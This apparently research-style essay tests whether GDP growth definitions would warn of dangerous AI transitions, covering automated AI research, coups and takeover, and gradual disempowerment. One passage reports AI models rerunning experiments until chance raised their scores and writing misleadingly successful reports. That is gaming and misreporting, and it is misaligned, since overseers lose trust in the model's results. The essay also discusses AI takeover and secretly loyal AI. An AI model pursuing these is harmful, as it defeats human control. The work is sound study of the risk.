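Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. He expected explosive growth to start with factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, rather than houses and hospitals. Ajeya Cotra added research and shipping logistics, and noted that Google already used AI to share work among its chips without anyone's permission (Christiano and colleagues). If some countries banned all this, others probably wouldn't. Yudkowsky answered that rich countries' regulators tend to make the same mistakes, as they do with migration.

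Christiano's argument is stronger in this exchange. A firm that makes chips for data centres faces far fewer rules than a hospital, and one large country that allowed automated factories could raise world growth by itself. Yudkowsky conceded that if the production of computing power quadrupled from 2.5% of the world economy, this would matter a great deal to an AI takeoff. But world output would rise by only 7.5%, so the most important part of the economy could quadruple without growth meeting any of the higher thresholds.

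The argument about investors is less secure. Yudkowsky replied that inventors often make their breakthroughs in areas close to the ones that get most of the money. Companies might spend a trillion dollars on AI while one team spends a billion on an approach that nobody else has put even $100 million into. Christiano thought this was possible for small projects but very unlikely at the leading edge of a crowded field. They disagree partly about whether one decisive idea is still missing, which economic data can't settle.

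Even if profits come first, the warning could be short. Six months of profits would show up in only one or two quarterly GDP estimates, and ordinary revisions can change those by a percentage point. Christiano expected a lead of years in most cases. He thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe, but added that this might come "too late to be helpful". He also expected a sudden takeoff if people refused for a long time to use AI to improve AI, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then changed their minds.

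### What has happened since 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano each named developments that would favour the other's view. Several of them are now possible to check.

| Development | Whose view it supports | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single AGI project costs more than $50 billion | Christiano's, weakly | Probably, since the planned cost of Stargate was $500 billion |
| Spending on AGI projects reaches $10 trillion | Christiano's, strongly | No |
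| AI as a whole grows slowly | Yudkowsky's | No |
| AI seems very intelligent but adds little economic value | Yudkowsky's | Partly |
| AI repeats the machine-learning research of 2020 without human help before world output doubles in four years | Yudkowsky's | Perhaps close |

Revenue has largely followed Christiano's prediction. He guessed that AI coding tools might earn up to $10 million a year at first and then double their revenue annually, which would have put that revenue at a few hundred million dollars by now. That is less than 1% of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together earned by July 2026. Coding tools almost certainly account for much more than that share, so if anything he underestimated how quickly companies would find profitable uses. Yudkowsky had said that neither stagnation nor a great leap in coding tools would surprise him much, so the growth in revenue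 is weak evidence against him.

AI capabilities have moved further ahead of world output than Christiano's view would suggest. An Anthropic model found the central algorithm of a major result in computer science without human help, in a year when the IMF expects world growth of 3.1%. Christiano had said that a large mismatch between what AI seems able to do and what it achieves would be a sign that Yudkowsky was right. But $100 billion of revenue isn't negligible and is growing fast, so the mismatch could still close.

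Self-driving cars provide some evidence for each side. Regulators let them onto the roads before any catastrophe, as Christiano expected. Alexander estimates in *My AI Opinions* that regulation delayed Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, by about five years. That delay is modest for a car company, but AI has changed enormously in the five years since the debate.

Alexander's forecast falls between Christiano's and Kokotajlo's. He gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. From that date, his median is four years until AI is clearly smarter than the best people in most fields, and ten years until AI actually does half of knowledge work. So the better AI usually arrives before firms have finished adopting the weaker one, as Kokotajlo argued. But Alexander's median for the point of no return is also ten years, because he thinks AI probably has to spread before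 people lose the ability to stop it. In the scenario he finds most likely, growth explodes in the late 2030s or early 2040s, at around the same time as the point of no return.

Whether control could be lost before growth speeds up may depend on how soon powerful AI arrives. Christiano said in his discussion with Yudkowsky that he wouldn't have much confidence in his own forecast if upheaval began as early as 2025. If human-level AI arrives at the start of 2030, and world output grows by about 3% in 2026, output would have to grow by about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 to complete a four-year doubling first, which almost nobody expects. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 therefore has good reason to think it will arrive before growth has given much warning, whereas a forecast of 2040 leaves time for the economy to speed up first.

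## Dangerous transitions tested against the growth definitions

How much warning GDP growth gives depends on what goes wrong. A coup, an epidemic and a slow decline in wages are too different for one general argument about delays to cover, so each has to be compared separately with Davidson's threshold of 30% growth and Christiano's doubling test.

A growth definition might miss a dangerous transition for three main reasons:

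- The danger comes too early, before output has had time to respond.
- A stagnant sector caps measured growth, so output never responds enough.
- Statisticians don't count the activity, or count it for much less than it is worth.

These reasons can overlap, but it matters which one mainly explains a miss, because better statistics would fix only the misses that come from accounting. A danger that comes too early may still show up in growth later, which would help a historian date the arrival of transformative AI but wouldn't help anyone prevent the harm.

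### AI research inside a few companies

The best evidence on automated AI research comes from a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much Anthropic's own AI speeds up its work. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

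Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than that:

1. AI capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally, the contribution of labour is its square root, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold.
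3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To keep up the pace, the increase in labour may by now have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and the square root in the second step is an assumption. Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

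Faster research inside a laboratory adds almost nothing directly to GDP. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 researchers who cost $1 million a year each, and AI makes them ten times as fast. The national accounts still record $2 billion of salaries, plus the cost of the computing. If statisticians valued the extra work at the old rate, they would add $18 billion, or about 0.015% of world output. The accounts undercount this research, but the main reason it barely shows up in growth is that too few people do it to have much direct effect on world output, even at ten times the speed.

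The danger lies in what this research leads to. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and they don't think companies are on track to make such systems safe. If they are right and world output grows by 3% in 2027, it will have risen by only about 14% in the four years to the end of that year. Growth would be far below 30%, and the doubling test would give no result until output had doubled in a single year.

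Other tests suggest that AI is further from replacing researchers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on AI chips and asked them to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human-invented technique that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. After Epoch AI adjusted for the extra time GPT-5.6 Sol's technique took, it achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Claude Fable 5's technique made no real difference. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups gave a misleading impression of success.

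In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and those papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. An AI that can't plan a project may still save an experienced researcher weeks of programming, and Anthropic's staff have internal models that Epoch AI didn't test. But the failures make a complete takeover of research in 2027 look less certain than the speed-up alone suggests. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar split among observers of AI research. Some expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

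The best reason to expect growth to reveal automated research is that AI companies can sell the same skills to other businesses. An AI that writes code for a laboratory can also write it for a bank. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses AI companies' revenue as one way to forecast when coding will be fully automated, so even Kokotajlo thinks commercial data can be informative. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

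Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, which was $100 billion a year by July 2026, kept growing eightfold a year. It would pass $6 trillion in two years and $51 trillion in three. If each dollar of revenue added a dollar to world output, and everything else grew by 3%, world growth would be 3.6% in the first year, 7.5% in the second and 36% in the third. Growth would pass 30% in the year to July 2029, up to two years after Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers. The takeoff would be fast by the doubling test, because AI output would grow much more than threefold a year.

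That extrapolation is generous, since companies would struggle to find enough chips for it. Ordinary office work may also prove harder to automate than the revenue suggests. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65% on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. A firm that can trust an AI with two-thirds of a job still needs someone to do the rest. So revenue would give some warning of automated research, but the warning from world growth would probably come too late.

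### A small group or an AI that seizes power

Soldiers and officials have stopped many coups by refusing to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could staff the army and ministries with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone who builds AI systems could give them a secret loyalty before the government buys them. Or a few people in a company or a government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup.

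None of these scenarios requires world output to grow, so they could happen without meeting the 30% growth threshold that Davidson had proposed four years earlier. A new regime takes over the same farms, offices and power stations as the old one. If anything, output might fall. If a country produces a quarter of world output, a 4% loss from strikes and capital flight there would lower world growth by one percentage point, which would look like a mild slowdown.

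Growth might still come first, because an AI that can replace soldiers and officials can probably replace many other workers. Firms often adopt new software sooner than ministries do, so much of the private economy might already have changed by the time a government had automated its army. This argument is strong when a head of state needs thousands of loyal machines, but much weaker when a few people have exclusive access to a powerful model, since they could act before anyone else could buy it.

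Anyone who wanted to keep power against foreign rivals would also need industry to supply weapons, chips and electricity. But even a huge war effort can fall short of the growth thresholds. During the most intense mobilisation in American history, output grew by 17–19% a year from 1941 to 1943, and it rose by a little more than three-quarters over the four fastest-growing years of the war. A country that armed itself with AI at the same pace would meet neither Davidson's threshold nor the first half of the doubling test, even if its economy made up the whole world's output.

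An AI that wanted to do without people altogether would have to build enough robots to run mines, factories and power lines, and output would probably explode while it did so. The takeover would then show up in growth figures, but only after people had lost the power to reverse it. This delay doesn't depend on any cap on growth.

### Biological and cyber harm

Doing harm requires far fewer abilities than speeding up economic growth. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* makes this point about technology in general, arguing that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe but none could speed up world growth. Kokotajlo doesn't list these actors, and "dozens" may be too many, but several nuclear powers could kill a large part of humanity, and none could raise world growth to 10%.

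The evidence that AI already makes such harm easier is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Those models are well over a year old, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones.

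Cyberattacks have changed more visibly. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The centre said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. They are a serious nuisance but still far from a transition in the sense used in this debate.

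A catastrophic attack could reduce GDP, but growth definitions have no threshold for a fall. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, when the Covid pandemic killed millions of people. GDP also leaves out the value of the lives lost and doesn't subtract the value of stolen secrets. It would even count some of the damage as a gain, since the work of programmers paid to rebuild a hospital's records after an attack can add to measured output.

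The commercial reply applies here too. A model that understands pathogens can help develop medicines, and one that finds flaws in software can help repair them. But new medicines take years to reach patients, and much security spending is an intermediate cost. Suppose the world spends 0.2% of its output on computer security, and AI makes it spend five times as much within a year. Even if all of that spending counted as final output and replaced no other spending, world growth would rise by only 0.8 percentage points, too little to meet either definition.

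A defender of the growth definitions could fairly answer that nobody uses "transformative AI" to mean a single attack. Anyone deciding when biological defences have to be ready should therefore use a forecast of something other than growth.

### AI that states keep off the market

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo also imagines a kind of cold war in which most of the world's best AI research isn't for sale. The technology could speed up growth, but the superpowers hoard it.

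Accounting matters most in this case, because statisticians usually value what a government provides at cost, since nobody buys it at a market price. Suppose a secret programme uses AI to do the work of 50 million engineers and analysts, who would cost $5 trillion a year at $100,000 each. If the computing costs $200 billion, the programme adds only about that much to GDP. That is less than 0.2% of world output, whereas the same work at human wages would come to about 4%.

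Yet even if statisticians knew of the programme and valued it at human wages, growth would stay well below 30%. To reach that threshold by itself, the programme would have to add the work of 360 million such people within one year. The growth definition misses this transition partly because a large part of what the government can do doesn't show up in the accounts, and partly because the AI makes nothing for anyone but the government.

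Secrecy on that scale would be hard to maintain. The data centres need chips and electricity, and their construction counts as investment even if nobody outside knows what they are for. A government that kept its AI off the market would also give up enormous tax revenue. If a rival sold similar AI, its economy would grow faster and could eventually pay for a larger army. These pressures make it unlikely that states could hoard AI for decades, but they give much less assurance over two or three years, which might be long enough to gain a decisive military lead.

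A milder form of hoarding already exists, since Anthropic's staff work with internal models that customers can't buy. Commercial pressure has kept such gaps short so far. But a company might withhold its best model for longer if it decided the model was worth more as a researcher than as a product. The company's sales would then be a worse measure of what its models can do.

### A gradual loss of influence

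People can lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people's work. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and household spending about 70%, so firms mostly have to make things that workers want to buy. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and staff.

If AI replaces human workers, income no longer goes mainly to workers. Firms then have less reason to produce what households want, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from the change can spend some of that profit lobbying for laws that allow more of it. Each firm and ministry may only be trying to keep up with its competitors. All of this can happen without a sudden advance in AI or a plot by AI systems.

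Kulveit and colleagues expect growth to be strong in the milder version of this future, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". People might be richer, through shares or government payments, but control an ever smaller part of the economy. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities in a world that looks very wealthy by economic measures. Wages may not be a clear warning sign either. In one simple model in the paper, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

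If this happens quickly, a 30% growth threshold would probably register it. The process depends on AI being cheaper or better than people at most work, which ought to raise output a great deal. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption makes fast growth even more likely. AI would correctly be classed as transformative under the definition, but a finance minister would see 30% growth as a triumph, and people might take the same figure as evidence that nothing needed fixing.

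People could also lose influence slowly. Suppose that over twenty years the share of output that goes to wages falls from 60% to 30%, while output grows by 5% a year. Output would multiply by 2.65, so total wages would still rise by about a third. Most people would notice they were better off, and the world would never come close to 30% growth or a four-year doubling of output. A growth threshold can miss this kind of loss because it measures the speed of change, and many small changes can add up to a large loss of influence.

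If measured growth stays low because only people can do some essential job, those people become the scarce part of the economy and earn a large share of its income. Nurses and barbers, for example, would then have more economic power. Low growth of this kind therefore offers some protection against the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, at least in the economy. It would do less to protect elections, or a culture in which people got most of their news and friendship from AI.

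When growth is slow because of new goods, as in Trammell's models, workers have no such protection, because machines can make those goods too. Their wages could fall almost to zero while real GDP grew by 3% a year. The way real GDP is calculated could do more to hide a disaster in this case than in any of the others.

### Growth without danger

The opposite error is also possible, because a much safer transition could meet the same growth threshold as a dangerous one. Automated mines, factories and power plants might raise world growth to 30% while governments tested AI systems properly, shared out the proceeds and kept control of their armies.

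Calling this a false alarm is slightly unfair, because AI that can multiply the world's factories could do great damage in the wrong hands. An official who saw 30% growth and ordered a thorough safety review would be acting sensibly, even if the review found nothing. But how fast growth should change estimates of the remaining danger depends on when the danger was expected. In his later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo writes that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where people lose control before growth speeds up. If so, fast growth while people are still in control would suggest that less danger remains.

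Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that people lose control before growth takes off, a 10% chance that they lose it afterwards, and a 70% chance that growth takes off and they keep control. Someone who sees growth take off with people still in control can rule out the first possibility, so the risk falls from 30% to 10/80, or 12.5%. If the whole 30% risk came after the take-off, seeing the take-off would leave it unchanged. Kokotajlo could therefore find the same growth figure reassuring, while Christiano could take it to mean that the dangerous period was just beginning.

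A recovery can produce fast growth without any new technology. If world output fell by 23% and returned to its old level within a year, it would grow by about 30% in that year. If it halved and then recovered within a year, it would double in that year, which would wrongly count as a fast takeoff under the doubling test. The Metaculus question on 30% growth avoids this error by comparing output with its previous peak, and the doubling test could use the same rule. World growth of about 6% in 2021 was mostly a recovery from the pandemic, so a threshold as low as Nadella's 7% would need the rule too.

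Bookkeeping can have a large effect on a small country's measured GDP growth. Ireland's real GDP grew by about 25% in 2015 without a matching increase in what Irish workers produced, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property onto their Irish books. Such transfers matter far less for world GDP. When statisticians improve their methods, they normally revise earlier years too, so the improvement doesn't look like growth.

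AI could still create a larger problem of this kind. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that American AI output, adjusted for quality, became about 27 times as large in 2024 while its value rose by about 145%. Suppose AI reached 2.5% of world output and then had another year like that, with no growth elsewhere. If statisticians counted all the improvement as final output, the calculation at the earlier year's prices would give a factor of 1.65, and the one at the later year's prices would give 1.06. Chained growth would be

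√(1.65 × 1.06) ≈ 1.32

or about 32%. World growth would pass Davidson's threshold mainly because of a decision about how to measure quality.

AI is only about 0.2% of world output by Korinek and McKelvey's figures, so this can't happen yet. But at its recent growth rate, it would reach 2.5% in about three years. Forecasters who rely on a 30% threshold should therefore specify in advance how to treat changes in how statisticians measure AI.

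### Where a cap would make the difference

Most of the dangerous transitions that the growth definitions miss would still be missed if no sector held growth back. Automated research can lead to dangerous AI before firms have bought much of it, and a coup or an attack can succeed without raising output. States can keep AI off the market whatever the elasticity of substitution is. Showing that AI would eventually automate every task would answer the argument about stagnant sectors but leave these cases unresolved.

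A cap on AI's contribution to output could make some of these cases worse, because a growth signal that would have come late might never come at all. Jones and Tonetti estimate that infinitely productive AI for all cognitive work would raise output by only 19%. Even if that whole gain came in one year, on top of ordinary growth of 3%, world growth would stay below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. AI research could therefore be automated, with all the changes to office work that followed, without a single year of explosive growth.

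The gradual loss of influence is the only case that the growth definitions might miss mainly because of a limit on measured growth. If machines took over nearly all work within a few years, output would normally grow very fast, so growth could stay near 3% only if scarce goods came to dominate spending. If the change took several decades, growth could stay below the thresholds without any such limit.

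Cotra's definition covers some of these missed cases because it assumes full adoption. A hoarded or unreleased system could count as transformative, provided outsiders knew what it could do and nothing capped the growth it could cause.

| Case | 30% growth | Doubling test | Cotra's tenfold acceleration | Main reason for a miss or false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automated in a few companies | Probably too late | Probably fast, known only afterwards | Perhaps in time, but hard to observe | Danger comes too early |
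| A small group or an AI seizes power | Late or never | Late or no result | Depends how general the AI is | Danger comes too early |
| Biological or cyber attack | No | No result | Probably not | Danger comes too early, and GDP omits much of the harm |
| States keep AI off the market | Not while they hoard it | No result while they hoard it | Yes, if outsiders knew | Little commercial use, and GDP counts only the cost |
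| Rapid loss of human influence | Probably, but it looks like success | Slow or fast | Probably | Growth hides who has control |
| Rapid loss of influence with scarce new goods | Perhaps never | Perhaps no result | Perhaps not | Measured growth is capped |
| Loss of influence over decades | No | No result | Perhaps, if full adoption would be much faster | Influence is lost before growth speeds up |
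| Well-governed automation | Yes | Slow or fast | Yes | Growth without the danger |
| Recovery from a collapse | Yes, unless compared with the old peak | Possibly fast | No | Output returns to an earlier level |
| New way of measuring AI quality | Possibly | Possibly | Depends on the same measurement | Statisticians change what they count |

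## Other ways to define the milestone

Most of the dangers that growth definitions miss come from AI that is powerful but hasn't yet changed the economy much. Some forecasters therefore measure what AI can do instead of what the economy produces. Others look for an economic figure that would change before world output does.

### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) separates takeoff in capability from takeoff in impact. Capability takeoff is fast if AI improves quickly as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Impact takeoff is fast if AI's effect on the world goes quickly from significant to transformative. Davidson thinks impact probably matters more, but it is harder to forecast because it also depends on things like regulation and scarce equipment.

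AI's capabilities can take off faster or slower than its impact. If AI improves enormously within a year but governments take decades to let firms use it, capability takes off quickly and impact slowly. If regulation keeps AI out of the economy until an AI seizes power by force, the impact is sudden, even if the AI's abilities grew gradually for years.

To measure capability, Davidson counts the years between two milestones. At the first, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and at the second it could readily automate all of them. The terms have exact meanings:

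- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's job includes some, such as working out what is wrong with a boiler.
- Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020.
- AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to it and could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority.
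- To "automate" a task, there must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. A brilliant AI that its owner could afford to run only once wouldn't qualify.

Open Philanthropy's summary of the work calls 20% a fairly arbitrary starting point. A single success such as self-driving cars might reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. People earn about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, so AI that did a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

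Davidson's best guess is that AI needs 10,000 times as much "effective compute" to do all cognitive tasks as to do 20% of them. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If it grew about threefold a year, the gap would take eight years to cross. But AI would also speed up its own development. When Davidson simulated this under many assumptions, the median time to cross the gap was about three years. It was less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than twelve years in another tenth.

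This measure could reach 100% even with a cap on measured growth. Davidson's growth model has such a cap, because unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold until technology improves or people build more physical capital. Davidson believes that by the time the measure reached 100%, AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

The main weakness is that nobody knows how to measure the percentage. By Davidson's arithmetic, 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $0.5 trillion a year, so the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn would be about 0.2%. Yet the best models scored 65% on Epoch AI's test of its own staff's work. Revenue understates what AI could readily do, and a test score probably overstates it, so the plausible range is very wide. The list of tasks also changes as people invent new kinds of work.

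Weighting tasks by earnings can also understate how dangerous an AI is. Suppose people earn only 3% of all wages from the persuasion, hacking and planning that an AI would need for a coup. An AI that excelled at those tasks and nothing else would be dangerous while still far below the 20% starting point. Davidson's framework can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, though the summary suggests this may be correlated with things the framework can predict.

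### Replacing researchers and outperforming professionals

In 2026, forecasters often define milestones by which people AI could replace. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project use the term "Superhuman AI Researcher" for roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Their later milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is reached when AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

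The researcher milestone is meant to identify the point at which AI can drive its own development, whether or not other industries have changed. But no company will have to choose between human researchers and AI, since it can employ both. Outsiders would have to rely on the company's staff to judge whether the milestone had been reached, and the staff may be mistaken or have reasons not to disclose it.

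The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more commercial definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale, and running it must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) when most of its panel would agree that such a system existed.

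| Milestone | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | Experts | 2030 |
| The same | Superforecasters | 2028 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Experts | 2050 |
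| The same | Superforecasters | 2047 |

Most of the gap between 2050 and the AI Futures Project's dates must come from different beliefs about AI, because the definitions explain little of it. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is more capable than the institute's AGI has to be, yet the AI Futures Project expects it about twenty years sooner. The institute's other conditions could add a few years. If AI at first cost a hundred times as much as people and its price kept falling sixteenfold a year, it would meet the cost limit in just over a year. The panel might take longer to agree, but hardly two decades.

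Some of the disagreement also comes from timing. The institute ran its survey in April and May 2026, whereas Lifland and colleagues wrote after METR's October report on Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The report therefore changed their forecasts a lot, but by much less than their forecasts differ from the panel's.

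The panel has underestimated AI before. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One of these famous mathematics problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. Proving a theorem is very different from doing the work of a whole profession, but the result is a reason to expect the panel's AGI date to move earlier.

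Definitions matter much more when the same people answer several questions. The experts expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks in 2030 but don't expect AGI until 2050. They also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average they gave a 24% chance that AI would matter about as much as agriculture and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans, which adds up to 35% for something like Karnofsky's original standard. Their median answers on AGI imply about a 20% chance by 2039 (an 80% chance that it comes before 2100, times a 25% chance that, if it does, it comes by 2039). Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but some experts seem to expect a transition as large as agriculture without AI that meets the AGI definition.

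The institute's definition of AGI is a poor warning of most dangers. One profession that resisted automation could delay meeting it by years, and an AI that a state or company kept to itself would never count, however capable.

### Kokotajlo's five conditions

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo proposes to define a slow takeoff by the circumstances that would help people cope with one. He considers the "crucial period" before the first major point at which people might lose control. The takeoff is slower the more fully five conditions hold during that period:

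- Smaller AI failures give people warning shots to learn from before any catastrophic failure.
- The important AI systems are varied, and are not all adapted from the same model.
- Many more people are aware of the risk and much more worried about it.
- Many actors share in AI progress, so that no few projects dominate it.
- The world has become strange and is changing fast, with new technologies altering the strategic situation.

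These conditions are much closer to what people planning for AI need to know than output is. A small group gathering enough AI for a coup would violate the fourth condition even while GDP looked normal. Some conditions can also hold while others fail. Someone who expected plenty of warnings but only one leading project would worry less about surprise and more about who controlled that project.

Kokotajlo admits that his definition has no "precise resolution criteria". He would rather work hard to make the right definition precise than use a precise one that misses the point. That preference is reasonable for someone making plans, but the imprecision makes forecasts hard to score. For example, the definition doesn't determine whether a takeoff with many actors and no warning shots is slower than one with warning shots but only one actor. Also, nobody can be sure when the crucial period is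 until it is over.

Researchers could measure some of the conditions separately. They might estimate the largest project's share of the computing power used for advanced AI, or survey the public about risk. Warning shots would be harder to count, because a company can fix a failure without telling anyone. GDP growth may be a fair measure of the fifth condition, since Trammell tentatively accepts it as an index of how fast the world seems to be changing.

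### AI accounts, revenue and electricity

Separate accounts for the AI sector would show its growth before it became large enough to affect GDP. Korinek and McKelvey, who propose such accounts, estimate that American computing for AI rose from the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025. Stagnation in other sectors doesn't lower this figure, which also includes computing that companies use themselves or give away.

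The accounts could provide warning of automated AI research only if they showed how much computing goes to research and how much to serving customers. Korinek and McKelvey had to assume an equal split. Companies could report the actual split, but official statistics change slowly. Statisticians first proposed counting research as investment decades before they did so.

Revenue figures are available now. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader noted that Anthropic expected to earn $34.5 billion in 2027 and said that anyone predicting AGI by then should expect something "far scarier". The reply was that revenue might keep growing two- to fourfold a year, mostly from programming, until AI could help with AI research. Companies might then devote most of their computing to that research and have less left to sell, so revenue could level off just as the danger grew.

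Lifland and colleagues forecast the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For this forecast, they prefer measuring how much AI speeds up those engineers to measuring revenue. They subtract one from the speed-up factor and extrapolate how fast the remainder doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, making the engineers five times as fast. This measure tracks the dangerous ability much more directly than sales do, but a company has to measure the speed-up honestly and publish it.

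Electricity use could reveal AI that never reaches the market, because even a secret government data centre needs a large power supply. For a given mix of chips, computing rises in line with power use. But power use understates progress when the technology improves. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, spending on power for American AI rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025, while computing rose almost tenfold because newer chips did more with the same energy. Better algorithms added further gains that don't appear in power use. Power use also doesn't show what a data centre is used for, whether that is answering customers' questions or planning a coup.

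### The leading country's GDP

If growth takes off in one country first, that country's GDP will show it years before world GDP does. National GDP is therefore a better measure for anyone worried about the balance of power, and it is easy to use because the figures already exist. But a leading country can have stagnant sectors too, and its GDP leaves out the same things as world GDP.

Many economists doubt that even very capable AI would raise GDP growth much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to imagine that AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, AI researchers finish years of work in days or months, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists still forecast American growth of only 3.5% a year, compared with a median forecast of 2.5% without assuming the scenario.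 The difference is about the size of an ordinary revision to a single quarter's growth, though it would become clear if it lasted for years.

The survey asked what AI would be able to do rather than how widely it would be adopted, so respondents could assume that regulation and old habits would limit its use. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, rather than of how fast AI would improve. Two economists could therefore agree on when AI will be able to do every cognitive task and still disagree about whether growth will ever reach 30%.

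### What bond prices might show

Financial markets could in principle give the earliest economic warning of transformative AI, because investors act on what they expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) divides transformative AI into aligned AI, which pursues human values and causes world growth of more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction. The paper argues that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise if investors expected either.

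People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders must then offer a higher return to attract savings. In the simplest model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + g/ε

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth of consumption per person, and ε measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and ε at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction raises ρ.

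In the model, a chance of extinction raises interest rates more than the same chance of rapid growth. If consumption has a 10% chance of growing by 30% next year and otherwise grows by 1%, the one-year rate rises from 2% to about 4.3%. A 10% chance of extinction within the year would raise it to about 13%. Interest rates are therefore the only economic measure discussed here that responds directly to the risk of extinction, even though GDP may look normal until extinction occurs.

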